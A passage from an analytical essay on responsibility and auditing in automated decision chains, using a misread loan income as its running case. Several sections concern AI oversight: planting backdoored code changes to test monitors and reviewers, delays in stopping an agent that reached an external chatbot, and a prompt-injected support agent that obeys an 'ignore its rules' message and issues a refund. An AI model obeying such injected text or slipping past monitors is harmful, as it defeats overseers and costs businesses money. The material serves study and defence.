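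This is the closest of these studies to the loan, because the fault was in the inputs, not the model. It also covered real work rather than a test, although no one assigned the errors at random. Unlike the loan handler, the staff had heard or read the caller's report and could look up the family's history, so they had a basis for doubting the number. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone fits this explanation. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to gain in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. Reading the income on a clear payslip should be such a task, provided the payslip is on the screen.

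### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An organisation can measure the quality of its own review by planting errors and counting how many get through, instead of inferring it from experiments on doctors. US airport security, for example, projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the test organisers already know.

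Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose the same for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where AI agents now do much of the research. They use "handoff" to mean delegating this work to AI rather than passing on a case. They would measure the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. Companies have let outsiders test the monitors in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers.

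In a hypothetical test, the bank plants 100 fictitious applications in which the extracted income differs from the payslip. In 60 of them the extracted income is too low, so the score rises and the rule refers the case to a handler. In the other 40 it is too high, so the software approves the loan without human review. The handlers notice 15 of the 60 errors.

```
reviewers' miss rate   =  45 / 60   =  75%
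end-to-end miss rate   =  85 / 100  =  85%
```

The bank needs both figures. Better handlers could lower the first to zero, but the second would still be 40% because those cases never reach them. The first figure is based on only 60 cases, so the handlers' true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 63% and 84%.

For every planted case, the bank has to log the error, the right answer, the route the case took, the handler who received it, what that handler opened and what they did. It also has to hide the list of planted cases from handlers, stop the resulting letters and payments, and exclude the cases from its ordinary statistics. Measured performance will probably look better than everyday performance because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

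### The time from flag to repair

A reviewer who finds an error too late may not prevent the harm, so Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts: from the AI's action to the automated flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from the review to the repair. They illustrate these with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an AI agent reached an external chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Reporting only the time to review would have made the response look almost immediate.

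These delays grow when flags arrive faster than people can read them. According to company figures cited in the paper, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of those. At that pace, an incident that produced 5,000 flags needing human attention would take 100 weeks to review. The company could presumably add reviewers in an emergency, though perhaps not enough.

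In the loan case, the first delay was a fraction of a second, the second was 19 hours, and the third never ended because nobody repaired the error. If the bank averages only repaired cases, it leaves out errors like this one and the figure looks better, so it should also report how many errors remain open after, say, 30 days.

For each case, the bank would need to record when the machine acted, when the case was flagged, when the review opened and when the repair was completed. The repair time is the most likely to be missing. A closed ticket doesn't count as a repair if the applicant still has a refusal letter. The bank also has to read these times together with the miss rate, because reviewers can shorten a queue fastest by approving everything the machine proposes.

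### Which cases reach a reviewer at all

Many organisations have people review only the software outputs that seem uncertain. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much can depend on the technical details of that rule. The study used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with human coders' labels. It tested eight set-ups, which varied in features such as whether the prompt included examples or instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

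Yorke then applied the same review rule to all eight, referring any output with a confidence score below 0.99. The share referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

| Set-up | Referred to a person | Accuracy of all outputs | Accuracy of outputs not referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Model reasons step by step first | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

One can calculate from these figures what share of errors a reviewer would have had a chance to catch. In the default set-up, errors make up 30.4% of all outputs and unreferred errors make up 10.5% (64.0% × 16.4%), so about two thirds of errors would have gone to a person. In the other set-up, the same calculation gives a share of about 2%. An organisation using either set-up could truthfully state that a human reviews every output below 0.99.

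The size of this gap is partly due to how the study obtained its scores. It took the probability of a topic code at one point in the model's output, which may come before the final answer when the model reasons first. The study also involved no human review, and it counted disagreement with the human coders as error, though the coders may be wrong. The practical lesson still holds, because a public body could easily make the same technical choice without noticing its effect.

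Sending cases to a reviewer only when several versions disagree would not solve the problem. All eight versions agreed on the label for each of 908 questions, but 191 of those labels differed from the human coders'. None of those 191 questions would have reached a reviewer.

To test its routing, an organisation has to log the score of every case, referred or not, along with the threshold, the version of the set-up and the scoring method. It also needs people to check a random sample of the cases it did not refer. For the bank, those are the automatic approvals. Without that check, the bank could miss cases where the model read an income as higher than it was, because an applicant who got the loan has little reason to complain.

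## Responsibility when many people and systems shaped the outcome

A bank that knows how carefully its handlers review cases still has to work out who was responsible for the wrong refusal. People who argue about this often use "responsible" in several senses. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a sea captain who was responsible for the safety of a ship, got drunk every night and was responsible for its loss. The first use refers to the captain's job and the second to what the captain caused.

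### Five senses of responsibility

At least five senses of "responsibility" matter in a decision chain. The table adds some invented details to the loan case so that each sense applies to a different party.

| Sense | Question | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What made the difference to the outcome? | The language model's misreading, among other things |
| Role | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The handler's, because the contractor's procedure says to compare the income with the payslip |
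| Blame | Who acted wrongly and has no good excuse? | The contractor's manager, who demanded 60 cases an hour knowing that a proper check takes two minutes |
| Compensation | Who has to make good the loss? | The language-model provider, if its contract covers losses from extraction errors |
| Account | Who has to explain the refusal to the applicant? | The bank |

A party can cause harm without being at fault. The misreading led to the refusal, but few people would say that a language model deserves blame. A handler who declines another application without opening the payslip is just as careless, and so at fault, even if the income really is 1,300 euros and the applicant loses nothing. Contracts and some laws, such as those on defective products, can also require a party to pay for losses when it did nothing wrong.

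Bovens described the duty to give an account as a relationship between an actor and a forum. Kroll (2020) argues in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that the party answering for an outcome should have either caused it or be culpable for it, because otherwise it is difficult to hold that party accountable. The bank meets this condition because its own rule recommended the refusal. The employee who signs the bank's letter only speaks on its behalf and may not meet the condition.

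Kroll also uses credit scoring to show that a forum has to choose what the account should cover. It can ask whether the score reflects the risk of default, whether the score works when applicants and loan officers use it, or whether the lending system as a whole discriminates against disadvantaged groups. In the loan case, the scoring supplier could give a good account of its program, but the bank would struggle to defend the process around it.

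The concept of blame comes from moral philosophy, and the duty to give an account comes from political theory. Cooper and Moss (2022) argue that the two can be brought together. This seems useful in the loan case, because a regulator who hears the bank's account needs some standard of fault to judge it by, and a finding of fault is of little use to the applicant if no forum can act on it.

### Many hands

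In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they were free to act differently. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, which in the loan case might be a chief executive who has never heard of the applicant. He also rejected blaming everyone in the organisation collectively, which would treat the programmer of the ticketing software the same as the manager who set the target.

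The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, shows how hard that can be. Kroll recounts that a software routine crashed 37 seconds after launch because a number was too large for its format. The backup had already crashed on the same computation. The guidance software then treated bad data as a real deviation from the planned path and turned the nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, began to break apart and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million. As in the loan case, the later software worked as designed but received wrong input. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers could each have exposed the fault, but each group concentrated on its own part of the project. Nobody held any individual or team directly responsible.

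The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computing in 1996 and added three other barriers to accountability. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) lists them as bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. In the loan case, the bank may describe the swapped digits as the kind of bug every program has, the handler may tell the applicant that the computer decided, and the provider may own the model but disclaim liability for its mistakes.

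*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) contrasts automated decisions with a loan applicant's dealings with a human adviser. The applicant can ask the adviser for reasons, object to them, and complain to a supervisor or regulator. Automation makes it much easier to dodge such questions.

A good trace helps outsiders find out who acted badly, but it helps less when everyone already knows who did what and nobody did anything very bad. Suppose the provider released a model with a low error rate, the bank's analyst chose a sensible threshold, and the handler followed the recommendation at the end of a long shift. The applicant has been wronged, but an investigator who knows all of this may still find no one who deserves much blame.

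### The responsibility gap

In the problem of many hands, several people each have some control over the outcome. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines create cases in which nobody has enough control to be held responsible.

The argument starts from ordinary machines, whose operating manual divides responsibility. If somebody uses a candle in the normal way and burns down the house, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because explosions are not among the things a candle is supposed to do. Matthias thinks this division fails for a machine that changes its own behaviour, such as an elevator system that learns from a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The reasoning has four premises:

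1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
3. The operator often cannot supervise it, because the machine is too fast, has better information, or would need a supervisor who costs too much.
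4. Society cannot do without such machines.

For a growing class of outcomes, it would therefore be unjust to hold any person responsible. The last premise rules out the obvious solution of no longer using the machines.

One objection to the premise about control is that people often answer for things they could no longer control, because they gave up control earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but could have left the car at home. Similarly, the bank chose to put an unpredictable model into its lending process. Matthias anticipates this and accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without warning of its dangers, but calls that "a different point" from responsibility for what the elevator did. The reply is fair about who deserves blame for the swapped digits. It is weaker for compensation and the duty to explain, which don't require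 control over the particular error. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than the argument justifies.

A maker can know that some errors will happen without foreseeing each one. Matthias replies that a statistic, such as 97% of elevators running close to their best performance, doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't answer the question of responsibility. But judgements of negligence often depend on knowing how likely errors are. If tests show that the language model swaps digits on one payslip in 500, nobody can predict which applicants it will affect, but the bank can expect about 20 errors among 10,000 applications and add a check.

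Part of Matthias's case also depends on machines that keep learning while they work. If the extraction model stays the same from one payslip to the next, the bank can test it before using it. The rest of his premise still applies, because nobody can read a neural network's knowledge directly from its internal numbers. That makes an error hard to explain, but the bank can still measure how often errors occur.

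Matthias's best example of a machine without a supervisor is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If an expert could check every result, nobody would need the program. The loan case is different because a handler was available and could have read the payslip in a minute or two. When supervision is possible but expensive, someone decided not to pay for it and can be asked to explain that decision. Matthias's premise is stronger where machines produce more than people can read, as with the 100,000 flagged transcripts a week at Anthropic.

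The need for these machines also varies by task. Banks read payslips without AI for decades, but planetary exploration and complex traffic control, two of Matthias's examples, are harder to manage with simpler programs. Even in those cases, a society that accepts a risk for its benefits can decide in advance who bears the losses, and Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as existing ways to share them.

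These objections leave a smaller gap than the original argument suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias as treating responsibility as a matter of degree, with people becoming less responsible as they become less able to control or intervene. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter in a Cambridge volume, treats the existence of any gap as an open question.

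Another view is that the gap is a failure of organisation. Kroll writes that many hands were responsible for the Ariane failure but that this "need not be the case", because an organisation can explicitly make leaders responsible beforehand. Courts already hold companies accountable as a whole and leave them to sort out individual responsibility internally. Even after the Ariane failure, the European Space Agency could blame its entire development organisation, and doing so significantly changed engineering practice.

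For the loan, the bank could make its head of lending responsible for extraction accuracy, with a budget for monthly tests and the power to switch the model off. If the head of lending skips the tests and a misread income goes unnoticed, this is ordinary negligence. If the tests were thorough and the model still misreads an income, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the head of lending has to explain the error and the bank can compensate the applicant.

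This answer seems right for most of what people want from responsibility. Like the older arrangements, it can't guarantee a culprit for every harm. In Matthias's own example, a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control loses it in a hole during a sandstorm, and nobody is to blame. The plan does depend on the head of lending having the power to run tests and stop the model. If the head of lending has the title without that power, the bank has only chosen in advance whom to blame. Kroll similarly warns that assigning responsibility can become a form of scapegoating.

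### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the operator nearest to a failure may absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish develops the idea from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and no display showed that staff had left another valve closed two days earlier. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble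 with a clogged pipe. Early news coverage still focused on human error.

In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

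According to Elish, regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed under that standard. A bank creates the same situation if it counts its loan software as correct whenever the software refers a doubtful case to a person.

Elish acknowledges that blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents after technicians entered commands quickly. The press blamed the computer, and the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits. Elish suggests that the technicians avoided blame partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software error. The technicians also had no way of knowing about the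 malfunction, except from patients who felt pain.

A more serious criticism is that the concept gives no test for telling misplaced blame from deserved blame. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. The official French report listed the crew's mistakes along with problems in training and in the system's feedback, so the one-sided story came mainly from the headlines. "Little control" is a matter of degree, and somebody still has to judge how much control a person must have had for blame to be fair.

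In a later case, blame and compensation fell on different parties. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software drove. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, had been looking down. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

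The handler in the loan case only partly fits Elish's concept. The payslip was one click away and the handler had the authority to approve, so some blame may be fair. The handler would become a crumple zone if the contractor dismissed them and nobody changed the target of 60 cases an hour or added a check of the extracted income against the payslip.

### The tracing condition

Elish's work concerns blame that lands on the wrong person. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what it would take for there to be a right one. Their account of "meaningful human control" has two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system has to respond to the relevant human reasons, which the loan process failed to do when it ignored the applicant's real income. The other is the *tracing* condition, which has nothing to do with software traces. It requires at least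 one person in the system's design or use who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects because of their role.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Three people in the loan chain are plausible candidates.

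| Person | Understands the system and its effects? | Understands their own role? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the extraction model's vendor | Knows that the model sometimes swaps digits, but not that this bank uses the figures to decide loans | Probably not, since the engineer thinks of the model as a general tool |
| Author of the bank's rule | Knows what a score above 0.25 means for an applicant, but has never tested the extraction | Yes |
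| Handler | Knows what a refusal means for the applicant, but not where the score comes from | Yes, since the refusal carries the handler's number |

None of the three actually understood enough. The engineer knew about the errors and the other two knew about the consequences, but under the condition, the bank cannot combine their knowledge. The rule's author comes closest to meeting the condition, because being in a position to understand is enough. If the bank keeps old payslips and lets the author use them, testing 2,000 of them would probably have revealed a few swapped digits. If the bank had denied the author access to the payslips or time for a test, the chain would fail the condition.

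The phrase "in a position to understand" is also the condition's weak point. A bank could satisfy a generous reading by sending one employee a manual, while a strict reading may rule out any large system whose workings exceed what one person can grasp. For the loan, a sensible standard would be whether the person had the information, training and time to find the relevant risk. Records of tests and training can provide evidence of this.

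### Measuring causal contribution

Computer scientists have tried to put numbers on responsibility. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a *degree of responsibility* for each factor that helped cause an outcome:

```
degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)
```

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this factor alone could change the outcome. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one supporter could reverse the result alone, so *k* is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6.

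In the original loan case, the refusal required both the credit flag (a score above 0.25) and a handler who followed it. Suppose an independent fraud program had also flagged the application, and the handler would have declined it on either flag alone.

```
one flag:    refusal = credit flag AND handler declines
two flags:   refusal = (credit flag OR fraud flag) AND handler declines
```

| Factor | With one flag | With two flags |
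|---|---|---|
| Credit flag | *k* = 0, score 1 | *k* = 1, score 1/2 |
| Fraud flag | – | *k* = 1, score 1/2 |
| Handler | *k* = 0, score 1 | *k* = 0, score 1 |

With one flag, removing either the flag or the handler's decision prevents the refusal. With both a credit flag and a fraud flag, removing only one changes nothing. Either flag would decide the case only after one other change, the removal of the other flag. The handler alone could still have prevented the refusal by approving the loan.

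The scores add up to 2 in both versions, so they are not shares of a whole. They also depend on how the investigator models the case. Suppose the fraud program runs only if the credit check raises no flag. The credit check flagged this application, so the fraud program never ran and scores 0. The credit flag scores 1 if the investigator may consider a scenario in which the fraud program raises no flag, but 1/2 if the investigator rules that scenario out as unrealistic because the program would certainly have flagged the case. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in an example where two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first.

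These scores don't measure fault. The handler scores 1 after a 40-second glance and would score the same after an hour of careful work with the same result. The credit flag's score falls from 1 to 1/2 when the bank adds a fraud program, although the credit check is no better. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter for moral judgement, and remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

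They add another measure, the *degree of blame*, which takes account of what a person knew. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across all the situations they considered possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one of them has a live bullet, though none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, they all have a degree of blame of 1/10.

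For the loan, the outcome to measure is the refusal of an applicant who should have been approved. Suppose the handler believed that 2% of referred applications were good ones with a misread income. The handler's degree of blame for declining without a look is then 0.02, because the decision would have responsibility 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest. If the contractor had warned its staff that the true figure was 20%, a lawyer could argue for 0.20, because the handler should have known. The contractor's records could show whether the warning reached the handler, but not which belief a court should use.

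Ordinary judgements about causes also depend on what is normal. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) considers a refined definition that takes this into account. The misreading was unusual, and the bank's rule worked as it did every day. The definition may therefore explain why most people would name the misread income as "the" cause of the refusal, even though the rule and the handler's decision were equally critical in the version with one flag.

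Compensation does not have to match the scores either. Chockler and Halpern note that under a standard American legal principle, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. If two children break a $100 bottle together and one has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other.

### What a complete trace settles

By the standard of Kroll's *Outlining Traceability*, a complete trace would connect the technical records to the human decisions behind them and to the broader goals of governance. With such records for the loan, and the ability to rerun the machine steps, an investigator could settle most questions about causes. But the choice of causal model would remain open in cases like the fraud program that never ran.

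The records would also settle many questions about roles if they included contracts, procedures and appointments as well as technical events, but these documents might conflict. If the bank's contract requires the contractor to verify incomes and the contractor's procedure doesn't mention it, somebody has to interpret the documents.

A trace provides evidence about who is to blame, but it does not settle the question. Azarang proposes checking whether an approval came from someone with the authority to give it, covered what the organisation deployed, and came in the right order relative to the evidence. If the bank's rule went live on 1 March and the only test of the extraction model dates from 15 March, the approval cannot have rested on that test. But Azarang's check does not establish whether the person who approved the rule thought about it or signed out of habit. Even if the bank knew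 what the handler saw and believed, people could reasonably disagree about whether a worker with 60 seconds per case should have opened the payslip.

Compensation depends most on rules outside the trace. The records can show that the language model made the error and how much the applicant lost, but a contract or law must determine who pays.

The trace would supply most of the explanation for the refusal, but the duty to explain it also comes from outside the trace. Kroll's chapter points out that an overseer can judge individual cases afterwards even where nobody could have written the right rule in advance. A regulator or court could judge in this way whether 40 seconds was enough for this application, but it would need the power to question the bank about it and to order a remedy.

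## Finding the step that went wrong

An investigator who has the full log of the loan still has to work out which step went wrong. Researchers who study AI agents call this *failure attribution*. The usual definition comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark (a standard test for comparing methods), and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) states it formally. A step contains a decisive error if correcting only that step and rerunning the rest of the process would turn failure into success. The faulty step is the earliest one with a decisive error.

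| Step in the loan case | Possible correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The language model returns an income of 1,300 | Return 3,100 | Score of 0.08, automatic approval |
| The scoring program returns 0.31 | None, since 0.31 is right for an income of 1,300 | – |
| The rule refers the case | None, since 0.31 is above 0.25 | – |
| The handler declines without opening the payslip | Open it, correct the income, run the score again | Approval |

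The misreading and the missed check both qualify. The misreading came first, so under this definition the extraction is the faulty step.

The rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite answer. It selects the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later step is explicitly meant to catch an error, failure becomes inevitable only when that step misses it. The contractor's procedure requires handlers to compare the income with the payslip, so under this rule, the review is the step that went wrong.

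Both rules are reasonable, but they lead to different repairs. A bank that follows the first will improve the extraction, which also helps in cases no handler sees, while one that follows the second will improve the review, which might also catch errors from other software. Either step alone could have changed the outcome, so the degree of responsibility can't determine which rule to use. An investigator should therefore state in the report which rule they used.

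The usual definition sometimes fails to identify a faulty step. If a credit flag and a fraud flag were both mistaken, and either was enough to trigger an automatic refusal, correcting only one would not change the outcome. Neither error would then count as decisive. A search of the log also cannot find a cause that isn't recorded there, such as the contractor's target of 60 cases an hour.

### How well people and software find it

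Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs by teams of AI agents. According to *SIRCA* (2026), 126 are fairly short logs from algorithm-built teams, and 58 are longer logs from hand-built teams. Human experts marked one responsible agent and one decisive step in each log. In the original tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

Naming the agent is much easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 agents per log from hand-built teams. On those logs, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. An investigator who correctly blames "the extraction model" may still have misunderstood what it did wrong.

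Experts also disagree. Chen and colleagues had experts label 220 failed runs independently before discussing them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the experts reached 0.72 on which agent went wrong and 0.64 on which step. Disagreements can be large in very long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) reports 185 pairs of labels that differed on the step, and only 31 of those pairs were within five steps of each other.

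In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that there is a single right answer. They asked three experts to read 289 logs and mark every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. Some disagreements reflect different ideas of good work. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. These disagreements are a good reason to show several candidate steps to whoever has to fix the system. They are weaker evidence against the usual definition, because the experts could mark minor faults as well as decisive ones.

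Accuracy has risen a lot since 2025, and much of the improvement comes from newer models. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model turns each log into a graph of which step used which earlier result, then follows the graph back from the failure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found the faulty step in 46.4% of the shorter logs by reading the raw text alone, and in 55.2% with the graph. The log's layout mattered far more for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Just grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%.

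| Logs | Source of the result | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-built teams | Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | Bakish and colleagues | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | Jin and colleagues | – | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro | Jin and colleagues | – | 91.4% |

The two results for hand-built teams differ by only about two logs out of 58. The 91.4% in the last row is less impressive than it looks because it was measured on a different kind of failure. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that its makers created by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error, so they know for certain which step went wrong. However, Jin and colleagues trained their method on other runs from the same collection, so it may have learned what inserted errors look like. Their method reached only 45.4% and 33.3%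 on the two parts of Who&When.

High scores can also come from the way people label failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading the log, gave the right answer 67% to 96% of the time. In many of the failures they studied, the agent gave up, and the labelling convention puts the fault at the point where it stopped. Of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) contained a step that demonstrably made the right result impossible. Among those, naming the last step did little better than chance.

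None of these benchmarks treats a human reviewer's action as a step that could be at fault. *SIRCA* comes closest, with a test on 50 logs from telecommunications work in which a user had complained about the result. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how well software would detect that a handler missed a check, especially since the log may contain no sign of the omission.

### Changing one step and running the rest again

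Reading a log can suggest a faulty step, but it cannot show that the step caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer service agent that receives a message with instructions to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, sends the money and writes a polite confirmation. A reader might blame the payment step, although the agent had decided on the refund one step earlier.

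*Replay* tests such a suspicion by experiment:

1. Restore everything to its state just before the suspected step.
2. Replace what that step did with a correction.
3. Let the same system continue from there, several times if its behaviour varies.
4. Repeat this with the original action as a control, and compare the success rates.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this procedure to test 13 AI models on 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop. Each model read the log of a run, picked a step and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued five times from the correction and five times from the control. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email, and with seven of their versions the agent then succeeded all five times. Another model changed the refund just before the email:

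```
effect = success rate after the correction - success rate of the control

new email, step 43:     5/5 - 1/5  =  +80 points
new refund, step 42:    0/5 - 3/5  =  -60 points
```

xAI's Grok 4.7 had the best average effect, 51.3 points, but the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model. The control matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try anyway. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.

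The experiment also showed that finding an error afterwards is different from preventing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol achieved an effect of 45.2 points when it could read the whole log and knew that the run had failed, but 30.6 when it had to watch the same runs as they happened and could step in once. The handler did not know there was anything to find, so the misread income may seem more obvious to an investigator than it was at the time.

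Replay is simpler for the loan than for an agent. The bank does not have to rerun the language model, because the payslip already shows the figure the model should have returned. The bank can enter 3,100 into the scoring program and then apply the rule.

| Run | Income | Score | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,300 | 0.31 | Referred to a handler |
| Control | 1,300 | 0.31 | Referred to a handler |
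| Correction | 3,100 | 0.08 | Approved automatically |

If the control had returned 0.27, the bank would know that it was running a different version or had missed an input, and the 0.08 would be doubtful too.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows why it is essential to compare the control with the original run. The researchers saved snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each snapshot five times. The five copies agreed with each other in all 24 situations tested, but they differed from the original run in nine situations when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the snapshots included it, every copy matched the original.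 The final result was the same throughout, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem.

An investigator who corrects an error also has to update everything that depended on it. If they change the income on the handler's screen to 3,100 but leave the score at 0.31 and the note at "recommend decline", they are testing a case that the bank's software would never have produced.

### Why an exact rerun may be impossible

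A language model can give different outputs for the same input, even when it is set to always choose the most likely next word. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains one common cause. A provider's server processes requests from many customers in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chips group their additions. Computers round as they add, so a different grouping can give a slightly different sum. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text may then change too.

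*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between supposedly identical runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation on several kinds of chips and found it significant for words to which the model gave a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1. A model would therefore probably read a sharp payslip the same way each time, but might read a blurred digit differently from one run to the next. Some software gives identical results however requests are batched, but the provider has to run it.

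The provider may also have replaced the model with a new version under the same name. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI supplies a system fingerprint that helps customers notice such changes. But once a provider retires a version, the bank cannot rerun it. To avoid this, a bank needs a model it can download and keep.

Outside information also changes. Suppose the bank's software had also looked up the applicant's debts in a credit register. A rerun six months later would find different debts. Who&When Pro avoids this by feeding stored results back to the agent, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp. This works up to the corrected step. After that, the system may look up something that it didn't look up in the original run, and there will be no stored result to return. A rerun must also be isolated from live systems, or the applicant may receive a second refusal letter.

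The human steps are the hardest to rerun. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a chatbot's replies in a finished conversation and keeps the user's later messages as they were. This isolates the effect on the chatbot, but the user was responding to the old reply and might have responded differently to the new one. The handler, too, cannot review the loan again as if for the first time, especially after learning about the complaint.

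The bank could instead give the case to other handlers. Suppose 34 of 40 handlers approve when they see the payslip next to the extracted income, but only three of another 40 approve when they see just the score and the note. This would be strong evidence that the screen layout matters, but it would not establish what Handler 17 would have done. Having a model play the handler would give even weaker evidence. Naagarajan and Streif found that one method of detecting failures from the text of a conversation worked well when GPT-4o played the customer, but hardly better than chance when another model did.

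### What to store, and what remains without a rerun

A good case file already contains the payslip, the output of every step, the model version, the rule and thresholds in force, and what the handler's screen showed. To keep replay possible, the bank would also have to store:

- the complete instructions to the language model, including any that the provider adds, if the provider will supply them;
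- the model's settings and the provider's fingerprint;
- a working copy of the scoring program, or a contract that obliges the supplier to keep one;
- the results of any lookups, exactly as they came back;
- the starting point of any random numbers.

Complete records are useful even if nobody reruns the case. Chen and colleagues gave a model either logs of only the agents' outputs or complete logs, which also included the inputs and a description of the system. The model found the faulty step in 17% of cases with outputs alone and in 30% with complete logs. Adding the ability to rerun the system raised this only to 33%. So for a bank with a limited budget, saving the inputs of every step seems a better first investment than building a replay system.

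Without a rerun, an investigator can still compare each step's input with its output. In the loan case, this points to the extraction, the first step that received correct information and returned something wrong. The comparison does not prove that the error changed the outcome, since an applicant with large debts might have scored above 0.25 with either the correct or the incorrect income.

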